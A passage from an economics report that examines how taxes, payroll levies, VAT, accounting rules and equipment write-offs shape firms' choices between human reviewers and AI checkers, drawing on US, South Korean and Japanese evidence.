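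Hemel's objection works well against the simple argument that capital is taxed at a lower rate. It is weaker against Acemoglu and colleagues, who calculate the best rates from how people respond to tax. In their model, leaving the ordinary return on capital untaxed, as a consumption tax does, is best only if the supply of capital is infinitely elastic. The choice of baseline therefore depends largely on the same disputed elasticity.

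Hemel also argues that if a firm can deduct any investment at once, tax gives it no reason to prefer a robot to a worker. A popular argument says the firm gains by replacing a worker paid $100,000 over seven years with a $100,000 robot that it can deduct immediately. But at 10 percent interest, seven yearly payments of $14,286 cost only $69,549 in today's money, so the fair comparison is with a $69,549 robot. The firm could instead invest that amount, deduct it at once just as it would deduct the robot, and draw on the investment to pay the worker.

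Watson (*Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*) and Muresianu (*When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*), both of the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, describe the immediate write-off as giving equipment the same tax treatment as wages. Muresianu adds that most long-lived assets are still treated worse than wages.

Michel agrees, and says the employer's payroll tax is the only significant difference left in the firm's own choice. He and Hemel both rely on the standard view that workers bear this tax through lower pay. The Swedish and Finnish studies of payroll tax give that view only mixed support.

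Even when firms choose neutrally between workers and machines, comparing both at full cost, society can still lose if taxes on wages lead people to work too little. Michel accepts that payroll tax changes how workers behave, but argues that taxes on investment affect savers in much the same way and that the overall burdens are similar. The top federal rate is 40.8 percent on wages and about 40 percent on corporate profits, including the tax shareholders pay. He cites a Treasury estimate of 17 percent for the average federal tax on labour and Kyle Pomerleau's estimate that average effective rates on investment are between the mid-20s and mid-30s.

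These averages include very profitable investments. As Watson explains, an immediate write-off removes the tax on an investment that only just breaks even, while unusually high profits remain taxable. When a firm is deciding whether to buy one more server, that purchase is close to breaking even, so the relevant rates are those of about 2 to 3 percent. The average rates matter more for where an AI company locates its profits.

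The 25.5 percent rate may also overstate the tax on labour because, as Hemel notes, Social Security contributions partly buy the worker a pension. Leaving out all 12.4 points of Social Security tax would nearly halve the rate, but it would still be well above the Congressional Research Service's rates for corporate equipment and software.

### The labour inside the machine

In Hemel's example, a bar that replaces its bartenders with robots is in effect replacing them with the engineers who designed the robots, who often pay higher tax rates than the bartenders did. Hemel puts the top marginal rate on labour income at 40.22 percent, while the rate for a low-paid worker with two children can start at about minus 26 percent because of a tax credit for low earners.

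This weakens the case against automation most for tasks near the threshold. If engineers' pay makes up $70 of the machine's $99 price in the earlier example, that price includes nearly as much tax on labour as the worker's $100 did. Automating the task then mainly moves taxed work from the worker to the engineers.

Payroll tax matters much less for automated checks that cost 10 cents each. Even if 3 cents of that paid for engineers' time, their employer's payroll tax would be about a fifth of a cent, compared with 23 cents on the human review.

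### Sales tax and VAT

Some taxes apply to machines but not to employees. Sales tax, for example, covers some software purchases but never wages. New York taxes software that customers use over the internet, at a combined rate of 8.875 percent in New York City, while California generally does not. The New York City rate would add about 0.9 cents to a ten-cent AI check and about 9 cents to an AI system that costs $1.00 per invoice. Many states also charge property tax on business equipment, including servers. Some exempt data centres, and Michel wants them to end that tax break (*The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, 2026).

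Value added tax (VAT), the main sales tax outside the United States, makes no difference to most firms because they can reclaim what they pay on business purchases. Banks, insurers and private hospitals usually can't reclaim most of it, because their services are largely exempt. A UK bank therefore pays 12 cents for a ten-cent AI check. If it employs a reviewer instead, employer contributions of 13.6 percent add about 41 cents to the $3.00 check. VAT would outweigh those contributions only if the AI check cost more than about $2.04 before tax.

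The balance is different for the model's threshold tasks, which cost about the same whether a machine or a worker does them. On those tasks, the UK bank pays 20 percent VAT on the machine and 13.6 percent on the worker, so the taxes the bank itself pays favour the worker. Employer taxes also favour the worker in New York City, where the sales tax is slightly higher than the employer's 7.65 percent payroll tax. In France they favour the machine, because employer contributions of 36.4 percent are well above the 20 percent VAT. None of these comparisons includes the worker's own taxes.

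VAT also applies when a bank hires reviewers through an outside company, so it favours the bank's own employees over both outsourced reviewers and purchased AI. A bank that builds its own AI system pays no VAT on its developers' wages but still pays VAT on rented computing power. Like the write-off for hardware, VAT on an AI system doesn't affect whether the bank also employs a reviewer.

### Taxing only marginal automation

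An automation tax has to fall on machines that replace people at little saving and spare those that are clearly better. Katz doubted that tax authorities could tell them apart. US tax law can distinguish between buildings, equipment and software, but some software helps workers and some replaces them. AI makes the problem harder because one general-purpose system can read an invoice, check it and answer the clerk's questions about it.

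Firms would also have a reason to relabel what they buy. Zwick pointed out that consultants already help companies reclassify parts of new buildings as shorter-lived assets, which can be written off faster.

Katz raised two further problems. Automation that looks barely worthwhile may keep a domestic firm competitive, and he cited French research in which automation raised employment in industries facing foreign competition. It may also bring larger benefits later. Self-driving lorries might at first save little and replace many drivers, but eventually make long-distance transport so cheap that new markets and jobs appear.

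Acemoglu agreed that the practicality of an automation tax needs more thought. He said that even if the tax proves impractical, reducing both payroll taxes and the excessive subsidy to capital would leave people better off.

### What the model implies for reviewers

In the basic model, either a person or a machine does each task, so the model doesn't directly cover a person who checks a machine's output. The closest equivalent is to treat reading invoices and checking them as two tasks. If machines do the reading, making them cheaper increases the demand for people to do the checking, so low taxes on capital help the reviewer. Once an AI system can do the checking at a similar cost to a person, checking becomes the threshold task, and the same low taxes threaten the reviewer's job. The policy of cutting the capital tax while taxing automation would then make AI for reading invoices cheaper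 and add an extra tax on AI for checking them.

An automation tax of 10.15 percent would protect few human reviewers if AI checks cost ten cents each. If 2 percent of cases contain an error and each error costs $400, a person who catches 60 percent of errors saves the firm $1.57 a case after the $3.23 cost of the review. An AI checker saves as much if it catches only 20.9 percent of errors. The tax adds one cent to the price of each AI check, which raises the necessary catch rate to 21.0 percent.

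In one variation of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues let workers use machines within their own tasks, much as a reviewer uses software, and the main findings do not change. In another, they let people choose how much skill to acquire. High taxes on labour then also discourage learning, so the optimal labour tax falls to 16.9 percent and the employment gain rises to 5.73 percent. This matters for checking, which depends on skill, although their evidence comes from high school completion and choices of college subject.

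In the model, a firm also can't leave a task undone, because output would then fall to zero. But a firm that drops its reviewer without buying an AI checker is leaving a task undone and accepting more errors. The lower tax on labour would make keeping the reviewer more attractive to that firm, but a capital tax of 26.65 percent would not.

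## Do accounting rules make software look cheaper than staff?

A firm that capitalises software reports a higher profit this year than if it had spent the same amount on reviewers' pay. This doesn't change the cash the firm spends, or the tax it owes, since tax returns follow separate rules. This difference in profit mostly disappears when the firm rents its AI.

### What US firms can capitalise

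The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) sets accounting rules for US companies. Its *Accounting for and Disclosure of Software Costs* (2024) summarises the current rules for software that a firm uses in its own business, Subtopic 350-40, which divide a project into three stages. In the first, while the firm compares options, it charges its costs against profit at once. In the second, it capitalises the cost of coding, installation and testing, which means recording it as an asset. In the third, after launch, it charges training and maintenance against profit at once and starts writing off the asset.

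Many developers now work in short, repeated cycles that don't fit these stages, so the board is dropping the stages. Under FASB's *Targeted Improvements to the Accounting for Internal-Use Software* (2025), a firm starts capitalising once management has committed the money and the project is likely to be finished and used as intended. A project fails this test if it has novel features that coding and testing haven't yet shown to work, or if the firm is still making big changes to what the software must do. The new rules apply to financial years beginning after December 15, 2027, and firms can adopt them early.

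The condition about novelty could keep a lot of AI spending from becoming an asset. In an example in EY's *A closer look at the FASB's amended guidance* (2025), a company approves the budget for a novel piece of software, takes 25 months to show that it works, and finishes testing a month later. Only the last month's costs qualify. If the company spent $3 million evenly over the 26 months, it would capitalise about $115,000 and record the rest as expenses when it incurred them. A firm installing a conventional system could start capitalising much sooner. AI has no special rules, so each firm has to judge how novel its system is. FASB expects most firms to capitalise about as much as they do now.

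Some staff costs also become part of the asset. According to EY, a firm capitalises employees' pay for the time they spend designing, coding or testing the software. If a clerk compares a new AI system's invoice readings with the old system's before launch, that is testing, so the firm can include the clerk's pay in the software's cost. If the clerk makes the same comparison after launch to catch errors before payments go out, the firm records the pay as an expense immediately.

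The same logic applies to fees for AI tools. In an example from Deloitte's *Accounting for AI Costs Associated With Internal-Use Software Development*, a firm buys a million AI credits in advance. It uses 200,000 to build a new system, 100,000 to maintain old software and 50,000 for general research. It can capitalise the cost of the first 200,000, but it deducts the cost of the other 150,000 from profit at once and records the unused 650,000 as a prepayment. A flat subscription that developers use for many kinds of work is generally an overhead, so the firm can't divide it among projects and capitalise the shares. Fees for running an AI checker on live invoices come off profit as the firm uses the service, because that work isn't development.

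### Why a trained reviewer is not an asset

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the rules that companies in many other countries follow. Under its *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets* (2004), a firm records research spending as an expense immediately and capitalises development spending only after passing six tests. The firm must show that the project is technically feasible, that it intends to finish the project, that it can use or sell the result, that the result will bring in or save money, that it has the resources to finish, and that it can measure the cost reliably. A firm that passes in December can't go back and capitalise what it spent from January to November.

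Under the standard, skilled staff don't usually count as an asset, because a firm has to control an asset's future benefits and staff can leave. Training them is an expense for the same reason, even though it may benefit the firm for years. In 2020 the committee that interprets the international rules applied this to a company that trained employees to provide an outsourced service. The company had to record the training as an expense immediately, even though its contract let it bill the customer for it. A firm that trains outside reviewers to check a client's invoices would probably have to do the same.

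Rented software usually isn't an asset either. The committee decided in 2019 that a customer who only accesses a supplier's software over the internet is buying a service. In 2021 it added that the customer must often record the cost of setting up such software as an expense when the supplier does the work, but can sometimes spread it over the contract. US rules let customers treat more of these set-up costs as an asset. According to Accounting Today's *FASB updates accounting for cloud computing costs*, a 2018 update requires customers to capitalise set-up costs that would qualify if the software were their own.

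| Spending | US accounts | International accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' pay for checking live work | Charged at once | Charged at once |
| Staff training | Charged at once | Charged at once |
| AI subscriptions and usage fees for live work | Charged as the firm receives the service | Charged as the firm receives the service |
| Setting up rented software | Spread over several years if it qualifies | Usually charged when the supplier does the work |
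| Building the firm's own software | Spread over several years once it qualifies | Spread over several years once it qualifies |
| Research | Charged at once | Charged at once |

### Three million dollars of software or reviewers

Suppose a firm makes $5 million a year before paying for any checking. It can spend $3 million either on reviewers or on an AI checker that it owns and capitalises. The AI checker is ready for use at the start of year one and obsolete after three years. The table shows profit before interest and tax, and EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Amortisation is the yearly charge for an asset such as software, so EBITDA leaves out the whole cost of the owned system.

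| What the firm pays for | Profit in years 1, 2 and 3 | EBITDA in years 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Owned software, $3 million in year 1 | $4m, $4m, $4m | $5m, $5m, $5m |
| Reviewers, $3 million in year 1 only | $2m, $5m, $5m | $2m, $5m, $5m |
| Reviewers, $1 million each year | $4m, $4m, $4m | $4m, $4m, $4m |
| Rented AI, $1 million each year | $4m, $4m, $4m | $4m, $4m, $4m |

In year one, the firm reports twice as much profit if it spends $3 million on the software instead of on reviewers. Over three years, total profit is $12 million either way. Total EBITDA is still higher with the software, because it is calculated after subtracting the cost of the reviewers but not the cost of the software.

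A fairer comparison is with reviewers who cost $1 million a year, since both options then provide three years of checking. The reviewers are slightly cheaper. At a 7 percent discount rate, paying them $1 million at the start of each year costs $2.81 million in today's money, while the software costs the full $3 million. A manager who looks only at profit would see no difference, and one who looks at EBITDA would prefer the software. A buyer who valued the firm at ten times its EBITDA would value it $10 million higher with the software, even though the firm will need to replace the software in year four.

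The profit advantage also fades if the firm keeps buying software. If it buys $3 million of new software every year, the annual charge is $1 million in year one, $2 million in year two and $3 million from year three, the same as a permanent $3 million payroll. But the EBITDA advantage of $3 million a year lasts as long as the firm owns its software.

### Renting the AI removes the advantage

A firm that rents an AI checker for $1 million a year reports the same profit and EBITDA as one that pays reviewers $1 million. The accounting firms Crowe and EisnerAmper advise that recurring AI fees are normally an expense of the period. If the firm pays for three years in advance, it records a prepayment and charges $1 million a year, but that charge also reduces EBITDA because it is a fee for a service.

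Set-up costs are a partial exception. A US firm that spends $300,000 configuring rented AI might spread the cost over a three-year contract, which would make first-year profit $200,000 higher than if it charged the full amount at once. But according to EY, the yearly charge has to appear on the same line as the rental fees, not under depreciation and amortisation, so it reduces EBITDA by $100,000 a year. Spending the same money on software the firm owned wouldn't reduce EBITDA.

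So the accounting rules give a firm that cares about EBITDA more reason to own its AI than to rent it. They give it much less reason to choose AI over people, because many firms buy AI as a service. Like the tax break on hardware, they don't affect whether a firm keeps a reviewer for AI it already has, because dropping a $100,000 reviewer raises profit by $100,000 whether the firm owns the AI or rents it.

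### Do managers act on reported profit?

This matters only if managers look at more than cash. *Investment, Accounting, and the Salience of the Corporate Income Tax* (Edgerton, 2011) collects several signs that they do. Chief financial officers surveyed for a 2005 study by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal believed that outsiders judge a company mainly by its earnings rather than its cash flow. Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew found that 27 firms paid a total of $320 million in tax on allegedly fraudulent earnings, apparently because admitting that the profits were false would have hurt them more than the tax did.

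Edgerton, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, tested whether this concern affects investment. He used the fact that an immediate write-off gives a firm its tax saving sooner but does not raise its reported earnings. In his example, a $900 machine brings in $500 a year for two years and the tax rate is 50 percent. If the firm deducts $450 a year, its net cash flows are −$425 in the first year and $475 in the second. At a 20 percent discount rate, it loses about $29 in present value. If the firm deducts the whole $900 at once, its cash flows are −$200 and $250, and it gains about $8. Reported earnings are $25 in each year either way, because the accounts spread the tax saving over the years in which the machine wears out.

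An investment tax credit, on the other hand, usually raised reported earnings straight away. If managers cared only about cash, a dollar of credit and a dollar of tax saved through faster deductions, measured in today's money, should have the same effect on investment. If they cared only about earnings, faster deductions should have no effect. Edgerton therefore estimated the weight that firms put on earnings as

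1 − (effect of faster deductions ÷ effect of the credit)

He used data on 12,457 US companies from 1962 to 2005 and compared industries that gained more or less from each tax change because they bought different kinds of equipment.

| Companies | Weight on earnings | Weight on earnings, allowing for changes common to all industries in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Largest 3,000 each year | 0.54 | 0.81 |
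| Largest 500 each year | 0.49 | 0.17 |

Most of the estimates are close to a half, so faster deductions were roughly half as effective as the credit. The right-hand column is the more careful comparison, because governments tend to introduce tax breaks when investment is weak, but its estimates are much less precise. The estimate for all companies is weakly significant, and the one for the largest 500 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

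Edgerton tested whether the results arose because firms discounted later deductions heavily or were short of cash. In either case, first-year deductions should have had larger effects than later ones, but they did not clearly do so. He still suspected that something other than accounting might explain the results, and called them more suggestive than conclusive. The evidence is also old, because Congress abolished the investment tax credit in 1986.

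Edgerton's model gives a rough size for the effect on software. If a firm deducts software at once for tax and puts a weight of α on earnings, it behaves as if the software were cheaper by

α × (1 − z)

where z is the value today of each dollar charged in the accounts. For software written off over three years at a 7 percent discount rate, z is 0.936. With a weight of one half, the firm treats the software as 3.2 percent cheaper than it is, or $96,000 on the $3 million system. If a ten-cent AI check consisted entirely of capitalised software, it would look about a third of a cent cheaper. The employer's payroll tax adds 23 cents to the human check.

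The same weight would halve the effect of the immediate write-off on the firm's decision, so the firm would treat the earlier $230 gain on a $10,000 server as if it were $115. Accounting therefore makes owned AI look cheaper but also hides part of its tax advantage.

### Cutting reviewers to meet a profit target

The model assumes that managers discount future earnings at an ordinary rate. But a manager who has to reach a profit target this year may care far more about this year than the next. Edgerton cites work by Baber, Fairfield and Haggard suggesting that firms cut research spending to avoid reporting a loss. Firms could cut reviewers for the same reason, since their pay reduces profit immediately and the errors they would have caught may not be discovered for months.

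The reviewer in the worked example does about 7,800 checks in a quarter, costs the firm $25,200 including payroll tax, and prevents losses of about $37,400 at a 2 percent AI error rate. If the firm drops the reviewer for the last quarter of the year and 25 percent of the resulting losses emerge before the year ends, this year's profit rises by about $15,800 and next year's falls by about $28,100. The firm loses $12,200 overall but may still meet this year's target. Accounting rules can require a firm to record a likely loss before anyone claims for it, but a firm that has stopped checking may not know about the errors.

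This incentive is the same whether the firm owns its AI or rents it, so it could affect more reviewers than the capitalisation rules do. It could also reduce training. Edgerton describes a model by Robinson and Sansing in which accounts discourage firms from investing in intangible assets by treating the investment like an ordinary running cost. Teaching a reviewer to spot an AI system's typical mistakes is that kind of investment.

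Edgerton's evidence is about equipment, and the work he cites on profit targets is about research spending. Neither measures whether firms drop human checks to improve their accounts. Research spending may be the closer comparison to human checks, because a manager can cut either without stopping this quarter's sales.

### How long AI chips last

Owners of data centres also have to decide how many years to spread the cost of their chips over. Investors disagree about the right number, because newer chips can make old ones uneconomic to run long before they break. The choice makes a big difference to reported profit but none to EBITDA. A $10,000 server costs $1,667 a year in the accounts if its owner expects it to last six years, and $3,333 if the owner expects three. If the owner chooses six years and the server is worthless after three, the remaining $5,000 has to be written off.

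The server lifespan assumed in the accounts doesn't affect the owner's cash or US tax deduction, but how long the servers actually last does affect what AI costs to supply. Suppose an AI check costs ten cents, including five cents for hardware, if servers last six years. If they last only three and the supplier passes on the full cost, the hardware cost rises to ten cents and the check costs 15 cents. A human check at $3.23 would still cost more than 20 times as much.

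### The new rule on employee pay

A US company's income statement usually groups costs by purpose, such as the cost of providing services, so investors can't see how much of each line is pay. Under a new rule, ASU 2024-03, public companies will have to break down their main expense lines in a table in the notes to their accounts. The table will show employee pay, depreciation and the amortisation of intangible assets separately, as Deloitte's *Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses* explains. The rule applies to financial years starting after December 15, 2026, according to Accounting Today's *FASB clarifies date of disaggregation standard*, and to interim reports a year later. For most companies, the first full-year figures will be those for 2027.

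If a company replaces $1 million of pay with software it owns, the notes should show pay falling and depreciation or amortisation rising within the same expense line. An investor could then see that EBITDA improved partly because it excludes the software's depreciation or amortisation. Replacing the same staff with rented AI would be harder to spot because, although pay would still fall, the notes have no separate category for AI fees.

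The table also won't separate reviewers from other employees on the same expense line. If a company dismissed every invoice checker and hired salespeople or engineers on that line for the same total pay, the figure for employee pay wouldn't change. So the rule would be little help in confirming that a company had kept the reviewers it received a subsidy for.

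## What did firms do when tax breaks for equipment changed?

When governments have changed tax breaks for equipment, firms have changed their investment by far more than the size of the break. This matters because the tax effects worked out so far look small. An immediate write-off is worth about 2.3 percent of a server's price, and perhaps 1.4 percent of a customer's AI bill. The effects of past tax changes on jobs are mixed, with total employment often rising while some kinds of work declined.

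### Investment moved more than the discount

From 2001 to 2004, and again from 2008, US firms could immediately deduct a large part of the price of most new equipment. *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Zwick and Mahon, 2017) uses data on more than 120,000 firms to compare investment that qualified with investment that didn't. Qualifying investment rose by 10.4 percent relative to the rest between 2001 and 2004, and by 16.9 percent between 2008 and 2010.

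For most of the second period, firms could deduct half the price of equipment immediately. At the 35 percent corporate tax rate of the time and a 7 percent discount rate, that was worth about 1.9 percent of the price of a five-year asset. The percentage increase in investment was therefore roughly nine times the percentage discount. Longer-lived equipment gained more from the tax break, which explains part of the gap between the two figures.

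The immediate cash explains more of the firms' response. On a $10,000 machine, deducting half at once cut the first year's tax by $1,400 more than the ordinary schedule would have. The firm paid the $1,400 back through higher tax bills over the next five years, so its gain in present value was only about $190. But a firm that couldn't borrow had $1,400 more to spend that year. Zwick and Mahon found that firms responded strongly when the write-off brought in cash immediately, but not when the cash would come only later. Small firms responded 95 percent more than big ones. Managers who looked only at reported earnings, the possibility that Edgerton tested, would have ignored the change.

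These percentages overstate what a write-off does to total investment. If a firm moved money from equipment that didn't qualify to equipment that did, the move shows up as a gain in the comparison. Both breaks were also temporary, which gave firms a reason to buy early. The write-off in the 2025 US tax act is permanent, so firms don't have that reason. The Congressional Research Service forecasts 1.3 percent more business investment, much less than either of Zwick and Mahon's figures.

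The AI boom will make the 2025 act hard to evaluate. Researchers often compare industries that gain a lot from a write-off with industries that gain little. The biggest gains go to industries whose equipment takes longest to depreciate, and servers depreciate fairly quickly. Heavy spending on data centres therefore raises investment by the industries that gained least, which could make the act look weaker than it was.

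### More jobs in total, fewer of some kinds

The same US write-offs seem to have raised employment. In *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior*, Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2020) compared counties according to how much the tax breaks were worth to their local industries. Acemoglu and colleagues report that investment rose by 3.3 percent more and employment by 2 percent more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure to the breaks than in one at the 25th, but wages didn't change.

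Garrett and colleagues put the cost to the government at $53,000 per job, about a third of the $163,000 that Acemoglu and colleagues calculated from their model for cuts in capital taxes generally. The $53,000 may be too low, because a job that moved in from a less exposed county counts as new.

Employment rose and then levelled off, while the stock of equipment kept growing. Garrett and colleagues conclude that firms can replace workers with equipment more easily as time passes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which equipment per worker rises when equipment becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour. In the county data, this elasticity grows over time and can exceed 1.

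*Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) uses confidential census data on manufacturing plants. Plants that benefited more from the tax breaks invested more and employed more people, but their wages and productivity did not improve. In the paper's model, most of this comes from lower production costs, which led plants to use more of every input, including labour.

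Cheaper equipment can raise a firm's total employment and still eliminate particular jobs. Suppose a firm has 200 employees, of whom 20 check invoices. It buys a system that halves the checking work on each invoice, and its lower costs help it sell 10 percent more. The firm now needs 198 people for its other work and 11 to check invoices. Total employment has risen from 200 to 209, while the number of checkers has fallen by 45 percent. Sales would have had to double for all 20 checkers to keep their jobs.

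*Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs* (Tuzel and Zhang, 2021) compared US firms that qualified for a faster tax write-off for equipment with firms that didn't, as individual states adopted the write-off. Qualifying firms soon bought more equipment and hired more skilled workers. Within about two years, they also cut workers in routine tasks. The hiring and the cuts roughly cancelled out, so total employment did not change significantly.

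The loss of particular jobs matters more to a reviewer than total employment does. A firm pays for hours of checking based on how many cases it handles, what share of them a person checks and how long each check takes. Growth raises the number of cases, so it helps reviewers as long as the firm keeps the same share under human review. If the firm hands nine tenths of the checks to an AI system, it would need ten times as many cases to keep its reviewers equally busy. Invoice checkers are also closer to the routine workers who left in Tuzel and Zhang's study than to the skilled workers firms hired.

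### South Korea's "robot tax"

South Korea is the best-known case of a government making automation more expensive. In 2002 it introduced a tax credit for buying automated production equipment, on top of ordinary depreciation. The credit covered robots and automatic warehouses, but also computers and software for managing orders, deliveries and sales. In 2018 the government cut the credit for medium-sized and large firms but not for small ones. *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun, 2026) gives the rates and evaluates the cut in a chapter written with four co-authors.

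| Firm size | Credit until 2017 | Credit from 2018 | Added cost of a $100,000 robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 7% | None |
| Medium | 5% | 3% | $2,000 |
| Large | 3% | 1% | $2,000 |

A large firm still received $1,000 from the government for each such robot, so South Korea had reduced a subsidy rather than introduced a tax. The press called the change a "robot tax". Yoon (2017), in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*, reported the plan as a first move that might slow automation. CFE (2022), a South Korean free-market institute, calls this a misunderstanding, because the government reduced the credit while tidying up tax reliefs generally. Braun supports CFE on the motive, reporting that the new government, which took office in May 2017 after the president's impeachment, wanted to reduce tax breaks for large companies.

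The government did not cut the credit in response to how much firms were automating, which makes it easier to measure the cut's effect by comparing affected and unaffected firms. But it also reduced research credits for large firms and the credit for safety equipment, and raised taxes on major shareholders. Those changes may have caused some of what happened to the affected firms.

After 2018, robot installations in South Korean industries fell by about 30 percent relative to the same industries in Japan. Within South Korea, they fell most in industries with many affected firms.

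A 2 percent increase in the cost of a robot seems too small to have caused the whole decline in installations. The decline also began in 2017, before the lower rates applied, although firms that expected the cut had a reason to buy robots that year. However, Braun finds that South Korean and Japanese installations moved in parallel before 2018. She suggests that the reform may also have changed firms' expectations about future policy, which could make them more cautious than the $2,000 alone would.

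Braun had no data on individual firms' robots, so she used their investment in all fixed assets. She compared affected firms with similar unaffected ones from 2014 to 2021. Many of the affected firms were small but belonged to a larger business group, which disqualified them from the small-firm rate. She also divided the firms by how easily they could probably raise money, judging by their size and age.

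| Change relative to unaffected firms | All affected firms | Easier access to money | Harder access to money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly investment, as a share of total assets | −3 points | No significant change | −5 points |
| Number of employees | +2% (not significant) | +4% | +2% (not significant) |
| Total staff costs | 0% (not significant) | +1% (not significant) | 0% (not significant) |
| Sales | +1% (not significant) | +6% | +1% (not significant) |

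In Braun's interpretation, firms with money bought fewer robots and hired people instead. She infers that most of these hires were at low wages, since staff costs hardly rose. Firms without money invested less. Operating profit rose by almost a fifth at the firms with money, which she takes as a sign that the old credit had led them to buy robots that weren't worth their cost.

The fall in investment is surprisingly large. The average firm in the sample invested about 6 percent of its assets a year, so a fall of 3 points is about half of that. Yet according to tax records that Braun cites, only about 5 percent of small firms and almost 25 percent of large ones used the credit. If a quarter of the affected firms claimed it and only they reacted, they would have had to cut investment by more than 11 percent of their assets.

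The evidence on hiring is also weaker than it looks. The estimated increases of 4 percent and 2 percent in the two groups are so imprecise that the true increases could easily be the same. Firms whose sales grew by 6 percent would probably have needed more staff whether or not they gave up any robots. An earlier version of the study, *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025), reported that affected firms in general had increased employment. The 2026 version finds a significant increase only at firms with easier access to money.

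A separate evaluation by Kang, Lee and Quach reached a similar result by comparing firms on either side of the revenue thresholds that determined their credit rate. According to Braun, they found that employment rose by about 3.8 percent at firms with revenues between 50 and 200 billion won (roughly $40 million to $150 million), and earnings per worker fell. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) cites this work as a sign that such a policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. A smaller credit saves the government money, so any jobs that result cost the treasury nothing, although the firms pay more for their equipment.

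South Korea has since moved to a single integrated investment credit, according to PwC's *Korea, Republic of*. The debate has now turned to AI. An opinion article in The Korea Times (2025) argued against taxing robots or tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for. It called for a 10 percent investment credit for ordinary firms of all sizes and more money for retraining.

### Why the US and South Korean results differ

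Employment rose in the United States when equipment became cheaper, but in South Korea it rose at some firms when equipment became more expensive. The most likely reason is that the US write-offs covered nearly all equipment, including lorries and hand-operated machines that need someone to run them, while the South Korean credit covered equipment that firms buy largely to use fewer people. Acemoglu and colleagues make the same distinction in theory, between a tax on all capital and a tax on automation.

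Evidence from Japan complicates this explanation. In *Robots on Sale*, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024) found that firms eligible for a tax credit on productivity-enhancing equipment adopted more robots. Firms did not reduce their workforce right after installing robots, and one to three years later they had more workers and higher sales. Adachi and colleagues conclude that robots may create jobs at the firms that use them. But firms that expect to grow are more likely to buy robots, and the jobs they gain may come at the expense of competitors without robots.

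What a firm does with new equipment also matters. Braun cites a study by Hirvonen and colleagues of a Finnish subsidy for adopting new technology. The firms mainly used the technology to make new kinds of products, not to make the old ones with fewer people. An AI system could create new checking work if it lets a firm offer a new service, but not if it takes over an existing check.

Braun also cites research by Eichfelder and colleagues on Germany, where investment fell by 17 to 20 percent after the government ended a 40 percent first-year write-off. They too found signs that the tax break had encouraged poorer investments. So firms react to losing a tax break as well as to gaining one, and losing one may not reduce their output much.

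The closest study to AI is about information technology. In *The Causal Effect of ICT Investment on Employment and Productivity* (2019, in Japanese), Takizawa and Miyagawa examined changes in 2003 and 2008 to Japan's tax treatment of computers, software and communications equipment. Using data on up to about 2,000 firms, they isolated the extra investment that the tax changes caused. This investment had no effect on the total number of employees, but firms employed more in-house IT staff. Productivity per worker improved little in the short run.

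Total employment can stay the same while clerical employment falls, as it did in Tuzel and Zhang's study. The increase in IT staff suggests that firms needed people to run and maintain the new systems. Some of that work resembles oversight, since somebody has to notice when a system fails, but an IT employee who keeps an invoice system running doesn't usually read the invoices.

### From factory machines to AI agents

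A firm that rents its AI would probably respond much less to an equipment write-off than the firms in these studies did. The strongest reactions came from firms that had to pay the full price of a machine up front and quickly got some of it back through a lower tax bill. A firm with an AI subscription gets no such cash from an equipment write-off.

The results apply more directly to the companies that own the servers, because they buy equipment that qualifies. But these companies are among the largest in the world, and Zwick and Mahon found that large firms responded least. A shortage of chips would also limit how many more servers they could install, however generous the tax break.

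The elasticity of substitution gives a rough idea of how much a lower AI price could affect reviewers. Suppose a firm splits 2,000 checks equally between people and an AI system, and the elasticity is 1.5, an illustrative value consistent with the finding that it can exceed 1. If the write-off made AI checks 1.4 percent cheaper, the firm would move to about 1,010 AI checks and 990 human ones. A 7.65 percent payroll tax alone, if the firm bore all of it, would move the split to about 1,055 and 945.

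An AI checker may be a much closer substitute for a reviewer than a machine tool is for a factory worker, because the checker and the reviewer do the same task on the same file. At an elasticity of 10, the write-off alone would change the split to about 1,070 and 930. Firms can also switch faster, because they can start an AI service one month and cancel it the next, whereas a factory keeps a machine for years. Reviewers might therefore not get the two years that routine workers had in Tuzel and Zhang's study.

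Studies comparing AI with robots don't settle how far the results for equipment apply to AI. Jeong and Jo, in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on Employment and Wages*, find that employment and wages were higher at South Korean manufacturers using AI and lower at those using robots. Park and Shin (2025), in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Robots for Employment and Labor Productivity*, find that employment rose with both, but that only AI raised output per worker. At the firms using AI, a smaller share of income went to labour. Firms that adopted both AI and robots initially added only temporary staff.

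Both studies compare firms that chose to adopt AI with firms that did not, rather than comparing firms that faced different taxes. Successful firms may have been quicker to try it. Much of the AI in Jeong and Jo's data, which start in the late 2010s, also predates agents that can complete a task and check the result without help.

Tax breaks for equipment are also a poor test of how firms choose between reviewed and unreviewed AI systems, because they make both cheaper by the same amount. Even a perfect study of bonus depreciation would mostly show whether firms used AI to replace the people doing the work or the people checking it. It would show little about firms that stopped checking the work altogether.

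These studies measure total employees, pay, broad occupations or IT staff, but none counts the people who check a machine's output. The routine workers in Tuzel and Zhang's study probably include some invoice checkers, but also many people who entered data or assembled parts. A firm could also keep the same clerk but have them read one invoice in 20 instead of every one, and no employment figure would show the difference.

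A direct test would need records of the human checks. Many AI systems already log whether a person approved an action and how long the approval took. Researchers could compare these logs before and after a change in payroll tax, at both affected and unaffected firms. If the firms also planted known errors among the cases, researchers could tell whether reviewers were still catching mistakes or only approving faster.

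## What kept human attendants in earlier automated systems, and what removed them?

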